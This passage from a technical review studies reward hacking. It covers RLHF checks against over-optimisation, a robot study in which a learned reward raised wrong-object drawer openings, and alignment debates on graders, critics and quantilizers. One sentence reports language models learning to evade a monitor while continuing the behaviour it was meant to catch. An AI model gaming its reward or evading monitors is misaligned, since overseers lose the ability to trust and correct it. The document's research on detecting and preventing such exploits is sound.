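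The reweighting itself probably doesn't explain most of this improvement. The full weights vary enormously from one comparison to another, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 in all the language experiments. This turns a weight of a million into 1.014. Their theoretical guarantee applies to the full weights, which they used only in a small demonstration with two-dimensional actions.

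The method also changes the KL penalty, which after each round measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a comparison based on single training runs, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time, ordinary training with the moving KL reference won 67.5%, and three rounds of the full method won 71.7%. The moving reference alone therefore accounts for about two thirds of the gain. A refitted reward model might also help just by making different random errors, so that old exploits stop working.

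The moving reference has a drawback as a plausibility check because the latest policy defines what counts as normal text. If an exploit has become common by the end of a round, the policy can repeat it in the next round without penalty. VICE, by contrast, treats the policy's latest behaviour as examples of failure.

### A reward model that reads the policy's hidden states

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update the reward model at every training step. Their method, R2M, also gives the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers that the policy's last layer computes while processing the text. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's representation of the answer, and the influence of the hidden states grows during training.

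The updates use no new human labels. For each prompt, R2M takes the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest, treats them as preferred and rejected, and trains on that comparison. A second loss term favours scores in which one answer stands out clearly from the others. R2M changes only the attention and scoring layers, so the updates take little compute.

This procedure could reinforce the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model gives a padded answer the top score, the next update treats that answer as the preferred one. In the reported tests, though, the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose from 72.3% to 78.6% after it was trained alongside an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Those figures are averages over ordinary text and do not measure accuracy on the answers that the policy learned to produce.

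R2M also improved the policies. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated chatbot benchmark, it raised the Llama policy's length-adjusted win rate from 28.4% to 34.5%. On Reddit summaries, it raised a smaller policy's win rate from 75.3% to 81.6%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the hidden states, gave 31.0% on AlpacaEval 2. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, worse than leaving the reward model unchanged, so the hidden states provided useful information.

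Huang and colleagues also cite the higher rewards during training as a sign of success. Over-optimisation would look the same, particularly since the reward model was also changing. The benchmark results are better evidence, but they do not show what would happen in a much longer run, where the policy might learn to produce hidden states that raise its score.

### Discounting scores that could easily flip

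Ono and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and adjust how the policy learns from it. They use a version of GRPO in which an answer's advantage $A_j$ is simply its score minus its group's average. The sign matters most, because it determines whether the answer becomes more or less likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's scoring layer would have to change to reverse that sign:

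$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Here $h_j$ is the input to the scoring layer for answer $j$, and $\bar h$ is the group's average input. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \varepsilon/\Delta_j$. It sets $\varepsilon$ so that a chosen share of answers, such as 40%, gets a negative multiplier, which reverses the direction of their update.

Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.6$. An unusual answer with an advantage of 2 and a distance of 4 from the group's average has $\Delta = 0.5$ and an adjusted advantage of −0.4. A more typical answer with an advantage of 0.5 and a distance of 0.5 has $\Delta = 1$ and an adjusted advantage of 0.2. The policy therefore learns to produce the second answer more often and the first less often, although the reward model scores the first higher.

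For answers with a positive advantage, the adjustment subtracts $\varepsilon$ times the distance. This resembles Miao and colleagues' penalty, but it measures distance from the policy's current answers to the same prompt instead of from trusted text. If all those answers contain the same exploit, the exploit doesn't make any of them stand out. For answers with a negative advantage, the adjustment adds $\varepsilon$ times the distance. An unusual answer with an advantage of −2 and a distance of 4 ends up with +0.4, so the policy learns to produce more of an answer that the reward model rated poorly.

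Distance also seems to matter less than the explanation implies. Ono and colleagues found that the multipliers varied mainly with the size of the advantage. On Reddit summaries, training without the adjustment won 21.0% of comparisons, a version that ignored distance won 54.3%, and the full method won 60.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from discounting answers that the reward model scored close to average.

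### How the checks compared in 2026

Ono and colleagues also tested several of these checks under the same conditions. They wrote their own versions of BSPO and AdvPO, a 2024 method that lowers rewards when the reward model seems uncertain. The figures are win rates in per cent against reference answers, with Reddit summaries in the first four columns and general instructions in the last two.

| Training | Pythia 1B | Qwen 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 1.5B, instructions | Qwen 3B, instructions |
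|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7 | 27.3 | 25.2 | 35.6 | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| No added check | 21.0 | 66.9 | 63.6 | 89.9 | 26.9 | 42.3 |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1 | 59.6 | 38.1 | 81.8 | 38.3 | 46.9 |
| BSPO | 40.4 | 78.3 | 50.0 | 63.1 | 31.3 | 43.8 |
| AdvPO | 47.0 | 58.1 | 69.1 | 90.0 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 66.0 | 72.0 | 91.2 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

The ensemble did worse than no added check on all four summary tests. On general instructions, it mainly prevented the decline that ordinary training caused, and finished close to the starting policy. BSPO had the best result on one summary test but did much worse than no added check with the two larger policies, though each of those results comes from a single training run. The preference data here also came from the starting policy, so BSPO probably defined familiar text much as the KL penalty already did, and may have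 had less to add.

SignCert-PO came first in five of the six columns, though its lead in two of them is too small to mean much. Ono and colleagues used the gold model's verdicts on the evaluation prompts to choose every method's settings, which a developer without a gold model could not do. The ranking does not seem to depend on one judge. Gemma 3, a language model from a different family, ranked the five training methods in the same order on the Pythia 1B summaries, although it gave all of them lower win rates.

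The large gap in the first column mostly reflects a late collapse in training without a check, which peaked at a win rate of 55.8% before falling to 21.0%. Stopping at the peak would have closed most of the gap with SignCert-PO. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, ordinary training with a different algorithm finished at 62.9% on the same task, with the same policy size and gold model. The algorithm and the length of training may therefore matter as much as the added check.

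Using five times as many comparisons to train the reward model helped about as much as adding the check, and a run without the check then finished at 63.3%. SignCert-PO also needed the KL penalty, and its gold score collapsed when Ono and colleagues made that penalty very weak.

On the Pythia 1B summaries, Ackermann and colleagues' retraining alone raised the win rate from 21.0% to 57.6%, SignCert-PO alone raised it to 60.0%, and the two together raised it to 62.3%. Each method alone removes most of the late collapse, so the other has little left to correct.

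## Robot rewards that pay for realistic but wrong outcomes

Many checks on language models look for answers that are unusual compared with trusted text or with the policy's other answers. *CriticHack* studies a robot failure that looks ordinary and is fairly common, where the robot does what the instruction asks but to the wrong object. In its main experiment, training on a learned reward made the robot succeed more often but also made this failure more common.

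Gumbsch et al. and Schroeder et al. found exploitation that was easier to notice, because anyone who measured the true success rate would have seen that it was low.

### How Robometer scores a video

Robometer (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) is a general-purpose reward model for robots, built by training an open vision-language model with 4 billion parameters on over a million recordings. It takes an instruction and eight frames of video. For each frame, it estimates progress from 0 to 1 and the probability that the task is complete.

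During training, the model also compares two videos and predicts which one does the task better, so it can learn from failed attempts that nobody has scored. Some comparisons pair a successful attempt with a failed one, or with a copy of the same video that runs partly backwards. To tie the reward to the instruction, Liang and colleagues also paired a video of the named task with a video of a different task, whose target progress is zero.

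The method seemed to work on a real robot that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table. During training, the RoboReward model wrongly reported success 45 times, often when the robot had handled another object, while Robometer never did. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer as the reward and to 55% with RoboReward.

### Opening the wrong drawer

The main task in *CriticHack* is to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. An attempt counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the middle drawer does not open far enough and the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm beyond its starting position. The simulator measures both drawers, but the reward model does not receive these measurements.

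The initial policy was a motion-generating diffusion model trained on demonstrations, without any learned reward. The researchers then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning over 40 rounds of 126 attempts each, using Robometer's success probability at the last frame as the only reward. For comparison, they trained the same initial policy in the same way on the true outcome, measured by how far the middle drawer opened. They tested every policy on the same 512 starting conditions.

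The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The changes after training, in percentage points, were:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True outcome | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals extend 3 to 5 points either side of these figures. Every Robometer run increased wrong-object failures by at least 9.2 points, and no run rewarded on the true outcome increased them by more than 4.1. The researchers then trained three more policies on each reward. Over all eight pairs of runs, Robometer produced 8.3 points more wrong-object failures than the true outcome did. Only the reward differed, so it must have caused the increase.

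The published recipe, which Liang and colleagues used on their robot, subtracts a penalty for every time step, adds the progress estimate, and ends the attempt once the success probability exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, Robometer's success probability exceeded 0.6 on 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes.

The effect was smaller with a different initial policy on a second cabinet layout. This policy had already trained on learned rewards, including Robometer. Further training on Robometer raised its success rate by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, mostly by teaching it to open a drawer, whether or not it was the right one. The researchers compared each attempt before and after this training, over five runs. Of the attempts that had opened neither drawer far enough, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Another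 45 attempts went from success to wrong-object failure, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

The researchers also ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical robot arm, without training them further. Each row below covers 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true outcome | 20.0% | 10.0% |

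The gap of 14.2 points between the two rewards has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so the robot trials confirm the direction of the effect but leave its size uncertain.

### Why the usual checks passed

A developer would normally check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. In this case, the success rate did rise, and Robometer separated the initial policy's successes from its failures well, with an AUROC of .850. But its AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was only .539, barely better than guessing.

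The overall figure is an average of two comparisons. If $S$ stands for successes, $W$ for wrong-object failures, $N$ for other failures and $F$ for all failures, then

$$A_{S,F} = \lambda A_{S,W} + (1-\lambda) A_{S,N},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. The initial policy had 424 failures, of which 72 were wrong-object failures, so $\lambda = 0.17$. The AUROC against other failures was .914, and $0.17 \times .539 + 0.83 \times .914 = .850$. Even a reward model that ranked every wrong-object failure above every success would have had an overall AUROC of .76 on this mix.

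The researchers then rescored the same videos with different instructions. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", the average score fell below .02 for both successes and wrong-object failures, so Robometer's scores depend on the type of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, videos of the middle drawer opening still averaged .75, higher than the .60 average for videos of the top drawer opening. The scores reflected that a drawer opened, but not whether it was the one named in the instruction.

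Its training may explain this. A video of a different task usually shows a different action or different objects, so a model can often reject it without identifying which of three similar drawers the instruction refers to. The bowl task may have been easier because a bowl does not look like the objects around it. *CriticHack* recommends adding negatives that show the same action on another object in the same scene.

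### Which outcomes become more common

The closed form of KL-regularised optimisation, derived earlier for texts, also applies to robot attempts. An attempt with reward $r$ becomes more or less likely in proportion to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. Adding up the attempts in an outcome class $c$, such as wrong-object failures, gives the class's new share:

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{M_c}{M}, \qquad M_c = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\big].$$

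Here $p_0(c)$ is the class's initial share, and $M$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all attempts. Under weak optimisation, when $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is approximately $1 + r/\beta$, so

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\bar r_c - \bar r}{\beta}\right],$$

where $\bar r_c$ is the class's mean reward and $\bar r$ the mean over all attempts. A class therefore grows if its mean reward is above the overall mean. It does not have to score higher than success.

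For the initial drawer policy, the overall mean was .32. One step with $1/\beta = 1$, treating every attempt as if it received its class's mean reward, gives:

| Outcome | Initial share | Mean reward $\bar r_c$ | $e^{\bar r_c}$ | Share × $e^{\bar r_c}$ | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | .64 | 1.90 | .326 | 23.2% |
| Wrong object | 14.1% | .61 | 1.84 | .260 | 18.4% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | about .18 | 1.20 | .822 | 58.4% |

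The new shares are the products in the fifth column divided by their sum, 1.408. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow by about a third, while the share of low-scoring failures shrinks. Successes and wrong-object failures have such similar mean rewards that even much stronger optimisation would barely separate them. With $1/\beta = 20$, the same simplified calculation gives 69% success and 31% wrong-object failures.

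The researchers made a more detailed prediction by reweighting the 512 attempts until the average reward had risen as much as it did in training. They predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. Reweighting can only change how often existing behaviours occur, while training can also create new ones, so the researchers treat the prediction as a first approximation.

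Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. This happened in a simpler set-up, where training only chose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise that start the motion generator. In two drawer runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. This is ordinary over-optimisation, and anyone tracking the success rate would notice it.

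*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimisation, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. The paper also shows that the change is largest when the initial model often gives both kinds of answer, and close to zero when it almost always gives one kind. Stronger optimisation can make agreement more common even when agreeing answers have a lower mean reward, because a few of them may have extremely high scores.

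### When two outcomes compete directly

In the second *CriticHack* task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. Half of the demonstrations stacked the red cube and half stacked the decoy. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, regardless of colour. More decoy stacks therefore meant fewer correct stacks, so the relevant comparison was between correct and decoy stacks rather than with all attempts.

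Robometer gave higher average scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. The researchers used this to make predictions for three arrangements before training:

- With the red cube in the first position and a nearly red decoy in the second, decoy stacks averaged .67 and correct stacks .55. The rule predicted more decoy stacks, and their share rose from 20% to 69%.
- With the same cubes swapped, correct stacks averaged .73 and decoy stacks .52. The rule predicted no increase, and the share of decoy stacks fell from 18% to zero.
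- With the red cube in the first position and a decoy that was sometimes nearly red and sometimes blue, the rule also predicted no increase. The share again fell from 18% to zero.

Training on the true outcome eliminated decoy stacks in the first arrangement, so Robometer caused the increase there. In the other two arrangements, policies trained on Robometer succeeded 88% and 84% of the time. Whether the reward model helps or harms on the same task can therefore depend on where the cubes are.

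The third prediction required knowing more about the policy. On their own, the attempts with the nearly red decoy suggested that decoy stacks would increase, as in the first arrangement. But the policy chose the same position whatever the decoy's colour, and Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy. Averaged over both colours, choosing the red cube's position earned higher scores.

### A check before training

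The growth rule gives developers a test that they can run before training a policy:

1. Run the initial policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the proposed reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than the attempts they compete with.

The researchers used 120 to 512 attempts for this check, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The simulator provides the labels for simulated attempts, and a person can label a physical robot's attempts by watching the videos. The check would also have flagged Robometer on the real robot's videos, where Robometer's scores averaged .59 for wrong-object failures and .10 for all the initial policy's attempts.

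They applied the check in nine studies, seven of them before training, and it predicted the direction correctly every time. Two studies tested a modified reward, described below. The other seven were:

| Study | Mean reward, wrong object | Mean reward of competing attempts | Predicted increase | Wrong-object rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | .61 | .32 | Yes* | 14% → 25% |
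| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | .95 | .79 | Yes | 14% → 26% |
| Drawer, published recipe | .70 | .63 | Yes | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, second initial policy | .70 | .34 | Yes* | 17% → 20% |
| Stacking, red cube first | .67 | .55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, red cube second | .52 | .73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, two decoy colours | about .45 | .67 | No | 18% → 0% |

*Prediction made after training.

The gap between the two means did not predict the amount of harm. It was .29 for Robometer and .07 for the published recipe, but wrong-object failures increased by about 11 points with both. The gaps are not comparable because the rewards are on different scales.

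The check also depends on choosing the right competing outcomes for comparison. In the second stacking arrangement, decoy stacks averaged .52 and all attempts averaged .34, so comparing against all attempts would have raised a false alarm. The researchers avoided this because they had studied how the policy chose a cube. Someone checking a less familiar policy might not know which outcomes compete. Finally, the check works only for failures that someone has thought to label and that the initial policy already produces.

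The nine correct predictions are also not fully independent, because several share an initial policy, a simulated scene or a reward model. The researchers say their full training experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward. They tested RoboReward-8B and the published recipe on only one drawer layout, and the physical robot only on the drawer task.

### Why gentler optimisation only delayed the harm

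A stronger KL penalty or an earlier stop might seem a simple remedy. For the second initial policy, the researchers measured the changes every ten rounds:

| Training round | KL divergence per decision (nats) | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 |

Stopping earlier reduced the harm but also gave up most of the benefit. Wrong-object failures score above the mean from the start, so by the growth rule their share rises along with the success rate. In the simplified calculation for the drawer task, even $1/\beta = 0.1$ raises the share of wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 14.5% and the success rate from 17.2% to 17.8%. A very strong penalty keeps both changes small but does not favour either outcome.

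The KL divergence from the starting policy, which was trained on demonstrations, does not reveal the problem either. It averaged 2.46 nats per decision after eight runs rewarded by Robometer and 2.33 after eight runs rewarded for the true outcome. But wrong-object failures increased by 10.2 points in the Robometer runs and by 1.9 points in the others.

### Putting the other objects back

The researchers' main remedy changes the images that Robometer receives. After each simulated attempt, the program returns the simulator to the moment each of the eight frames was captured. It moves every object that the instruction does not name back to its starting position, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction. A robot that opened the upper drawer appears in front of a cabinet where that drawer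 has not moved, so the robot gets no credit for opening it.

On the initial drawer policy's attempts, this *re-rendered reward* lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27, while successes still averaged .61. By the check, these failures should not have increased. After training, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the true outcome. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained on this reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

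Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything did not help. In the stacking task, two of three such runs ended with one success in 128 attempts, down from 24. A simpler rule gave no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, but it failed on the drawers. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer more than 1 mm, and training on the rule reduced successes to 25.

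The re-rendered reward needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator that can restore past states and a list of the objects each instruction names. It might also work poorly on tasks where the robot has to move an object the instruction doesn't name, such as a box blocking the drawer. Re-rendering the scene with the box back in place could hide the open drawer from the camera.

As another remedy, the researchers trained a small success classifier on 384 labelled drawer attempts, including some by policies already optimised against a learned reward, and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. From the second initial policy, this raised success by 15.5 points but barely changed wrong-object failures (−0.6 points). The classifier alone did just as well, with changes of +15.8 and −1.2, so Robometer added no measurable benefit. The classifier judged whether the robot had achieved the goal,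 not whether the video was realistic, and it needed task-specific labels, which a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why a realism score would probably not help

*CriticHack* did not test a plausibility critic, but its results suggest that one would have missed many of these errors. The videos that Robometer overrated recorded actual attempts, in a physics simulator or on a physical robot, and no object floated or passed through another. A robot opening the upper drawer of a cabinet looks ordinary, and the initial policy did it in about one attempt in seven. A critic that compared these videos with real footage, or with the policy's earlier behaviour, would probably not give them low scores.

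If a developer added a realism score to the reward and the critic scored every attempt the same, the share of attempts in each class would not change, just as adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy.

An uneven realism score could make the problem worse. If the critic scored the robot's fumbling attempts as less natural and took 0.1 off the reward of every "other failure", the overall mean reward in the drawer example would fall from .32 to .25. Wrong-object failures would then be .36 above the mean instead of .29, so their share would grow faster under weak optimisation.

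A critic trained only on videos of the middle drawer opening might catch this failure by flagging the upper drawer as unusual, but only because all its examples of "realistic" behaviour also met the goal. It would be acting as a second goal classifier, and a developer would need new examples for every instruction.

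## Whether a second critic can withstand search

A plausibility critic may fail even against implausible exploits, because a longer search has more chances to find the critic's own errors. Alignment theorists disagree about whether any such check can withstand search. Their dispute began with the broader question of whether anyone should build a system that searches for high scores.

### An agent that aims at its grader

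Alex Turner made the case against in *Don't align agents to evaluations of plans* (2022). Suppose engineers want an AI system to make as many diamonds as possible. They build an *actor*, which proposes plans, and a *grader*, which estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If training works as intended, the actor looks for the plan with the highest grade, a design Turner calls *grader-optimisation*. A plan can get a high grade by producing diamonds or by making the grader wrongly predict them, and the actor chooses between such plans only by their grades.

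Turner thinks a clearer goal would not help. Even if the task were as clear as picking five flowers, the actor would still aim for a good evaluation rather than for the flowers. He makes an exception for a grader that approves only a few plans written down in advance. The actor cannot fool such a grader, but the grader also cannot recognise a good plan that its designers could not have specified.

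His follow-up, *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading* (2022), compares two imaginary children. "Evaluation-child" cares about doing what his mother would rate as working hard, and "value-child" cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. As evaluation-child gets smarter, he finds more ways to raise the rating without working, such as spending time near a gym teacher his mother finds attractive.

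Turner wants AI systems to resemble value-child. He suggests rewarding a pre-trained model when it collects diamonds, so that it comes to pursue diamonds themselves. Such a system could still misjudge a plan, but it would try to avoid being fooled because that would lead to fewer diamonds. If it predicted that studying a certain kind of plan would mislead it, it could work on its manufacturing process instead.

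The argument is about what a finished system aims at, so it doesn't rule out using a grader during training. It applies most directly to the placement planner, GABO and best-of-n selection, which search for high scores by design. It applies less clearly to a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because a robot can learn to open the wrong drawer without representing Robometer's score. But the training algorithm still selects for that score, and in the experiments described so far this was enough to produce exploits.

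Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter than the actor. He also advises against adding more graders to rescue the design. He offers no experiment or proof for these judgements about future systems.

### Whether instilling a goal is any easier

Rohin Shah, who was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind as of December 2025, wrote the main objection in the comments. He agrees that an agent might trick its evaluator, but argues that Turner's alternative has a similar problem, because the engineers might instil a slightly different goal from the one they intended. Instead of value-child, they might get an "almost-value-child" who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Shah thinks a perfect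 overseer and a perfectly instilled goal are both possible in theory but unrealistic, and he does not find it obvious which approach would work better in practice.

Turner replied that a goal does not have to be exact. Someone who likes sweets has thousands of small habits that lead to eating them, and would still like sweets after losing a few. Shah answered that he was worried about the system learning the wrong goal, not about it missing a habit. If the engineers once mistook a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewarded the system, it might learn to pursue pictures of diamonds, and would then apply all its intelligence to making them.

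I find it hard to see how either design escapes the need for accurate scoring during training.

A second critic that catches false successes at that stage would help both Turner's method and the one he rejects. Shah expects techniques for better oversight to help instil goals too.

The two designs are also hard to tell apart. Turner's rough program for a value-driven planner starts with an empty plan, tries changes to it, and keeps those that raise the number of diamonds predicted by the planner's own diamond-valuing component. Shah asked why this was not grader-optimisation. Turner answered that his planner gets high evaluations as a by-product of planning, whereas a grader-optimiser plans in order to get them. An engineer would have trouble seeing that difference in purpose by looking at the search loop.

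In his comment, Shah considers an agent that chooses only among plans similar to ones that people or AI systems have already tried. He thinks this would meaningfully improve safety in the medium term, but that people will eventually want very novel plans, and then the original problem returns. He responds to the suggestion that an agent should choose from a "safe subset" of plans by asking what the subset is and why the agent's plans would come from it. A plausibility critic is a partial answer because it defines the subset as whatever resembles trusted data. Whether the agent's plans stay inside that subset depends on how well the critic withstands search.

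### Proposals for more cautious scoring

Several researchers had suggested similar remedies in 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) proposed research on *conservative concepts*. A system that has learned from labelled examples what a screwdriver is, and has to make one, should produce a fairly ordinary screwdriver rather than an extremely tiny one, even if the tiny one is cheaper and the classifier accepts it. A conservative concept would differ from the classifiers that accepted fooling images because its boundary would fit closely around the positive examples. It would also count against a better screwdriver with an unfamiliar shape, as multiplying the goal score by $p(x)$ does.

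*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists several defences against reward hacking, two of which involve extra scorers. The first is to combine multiple reward functions, for instance by taking their average or minimum. These could be different implementations of one function or different proxies for the same informal goal. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that some bad behaviour may still affect all the rewards, as happened when members of reward-model ensembles shared errors.

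The second is an *adversarial* reward function, which would search for situations that the trained system rates highly but a person would rate poorly, and learn from them. Amodei and colleagues note that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, in a somewhat subtle sense, than the agent it checks. Turner doubts that even a smarter grader would be secure. Shah thinks that a grader can have errors as long as the actor cannot find them, and that it could have an advantage if it saw the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself.

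### How much extra search a critic absorbs

A natural objection to all these proposals is that two critics combined are just one new grader. If a planner rejects every candidate with a realism score below $\epsilon$ and ranks the rest by goal score, its effective grader is

$$G(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \epsilon, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $g$ is the goal score and $c$ the critic's. $G$ is a function of the candidate like any other, and it can have exploits of its own. But the objection does not establish how hard those exploits are to find, and for a search of limited length that is what matters.

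Suppose 0.1% of a planner's random candidates fool the goal model and outscore every true success. The planner draws $n$ independent candidates and picks the best, so it chooses an exploit whenever it draws at least one. The probability is $1 - (1 - 0.001)^n$, or about 63% for $n = 1{,}000$. Now add a critic that accepts all the true successes but only 1% of these exploits. The rate of exploits falls to one in 100,000, and the probability at $n = 1{,}000$ falls to about 1%. For other numbers of candidates:

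| Candidates drawn | No critic | Critic accepts half the exploits | Critic accepts 1% of the exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | about 100% | about 100% | 63% |

The planner can draw 100 times as many candidates with the better critic before it runs the same risk as with no second critic, but only twice as many with the weaker one. In general, a critic that accepts a share $s$ of the exploits multiplies the safe amount of search by about $1/s$. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 answers, so budgets on this scale are realistic. At $n = 60{,}000$, the planner would have a 45% chance of choosing an exploit even with the better critic.

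The relevant $s$ is the share of exploits that the second critic accepts among those that beat the goal model, which can be very different from its error rate on ordinary fakes. For plausible failures, $s$ is close to 1, so the second critic adds almost no protection. A third critic that accepts 1% of the exploits the second lets through would add another factor of 100, but one that makes mostly the same mistakes as the second would add very little.

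The objection is therefore correct about unlimited search but has little bearing on search with a fixed budget. A robot that considers only 1,000 placements could benefit greatly from a critic, even if a search of 100,000 would find a placement that fools it.

### When the search follows both scores

This count assumes that the planner draws its candidates at random. A gradient-based search starts from one candidate and repeatedly changes it in the direction that raises the score fastest, so it can reach inputs that random sampling would never produce.

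For an input with 10,000 dimensions, such as a small image, a tiny step in a random direction typically changes the score by about a hundredth as much as a step of the same length in the best direction. The chance that a random step achieves even a tenth of the best gain is around one in $10^{23}$. The rarity of exploits among random candidates is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a gradient search finds them.

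Adding the critic's score to the objective may slow this search only slightly. If the directions that most improve the goal score and the critic's score are at an angle $\theta$, a step halfway between them improves each score at $\cos(\theta/2)$ times its maximum rate. Two unrelated directions in a space of this size are almost perpendicular, so the step improves both scores at about 71% of their maximum rates. The search is blocked only where the two directions are opposite, a condition that GABO's algorithm checks for when setting its penalty. A useful critic has to block every route to an exploit, and its training doesn't guarantee that it will.

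Research on image classifiers suggests that such routes often exist. Attackers can change a photograph slightly so that a network mislabels it, and many researchers have built detectors for these altered images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated all ten detection methods they examined by designing attacks that took the detector into account. Their attacks started from real photographs and needed only small changes, so the result does not transfer directly to robot scenes or text. But it shows that a detector's accuracy against attacks aimed only at the classifier is little evidence of its accuracy against attacks aimed at both.

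Reinforcement learning falls between blind sampling and gradient search on the input. The policy must first produce an exploit by chance, but training then makes similar outputs more common. Suppose the odds of producing a rewarded exploit double every round. Starting from one in 1,000, the policy reaches even odds after about 10 rounds. A critic that cuts the starting odds to one in 100,000 would make blind sampling take about 100 times as many samples to find an exploit, but it would delay the policy by only about seven rounds.

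All this assumes that the optimiser receives the critic's score, as the policy does with the frozen hallucination critic in HaWMPO. Language models trained against a monitor have sometimes learned to evade it while continuing the behaviour it was meant to catch. A developer could instead use the critic only to inspect the results of training, so that the policy gets no feedback on how to satisfy it. Repeatedly restarting training until the critic approves would still select for policies that satisfy it, but ten restarts are a far weaker search than thousands of policy updates.

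### Sampling from the top instead of maximising

Another response is to weaken the search itself. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Taylor proposed a system that picks at random from the best-scoring candidates instead of taking the single best. It needs a *base distribution* $\gamma$ that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a person might take. A *q-quantilizer* ranks the candidates by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the probability in $\gamma$, and samples from that part in proportion to the original probabilities:

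$$Q_q(x) = \begin{cases} \gamma(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

(Ties at the cut-off need a small adjustment.) No candidate becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. For any cost $c(x)$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q_q}[c(x)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \gamma}[c(x)].$$

If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. The bound holds even if the score is badly wrong and nobody had thought of the disaster. Taylor also proved that no other way of choosing achieves a higher expected score while giving the same guarantee for every possible cost function.

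The KL penalty gives no such guarantee for individual outputs, because it limits an average. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, a penalty of $\beta = 1$ let a string of nonsense rise from one in a billion answers to 22.8% of them. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would have kept it to one in ten million.

A plausibility critic can make a quantilizer more useful by removing exploits from the base distribution. In the planner example, suppose true successes make up 1% of the candidates and rank just below the exploits. The results are then approximately:

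| Fraction kept, $q$ | Exploits, no critic | Successes, no critic | Exploits, with critic | Successes, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 10% |
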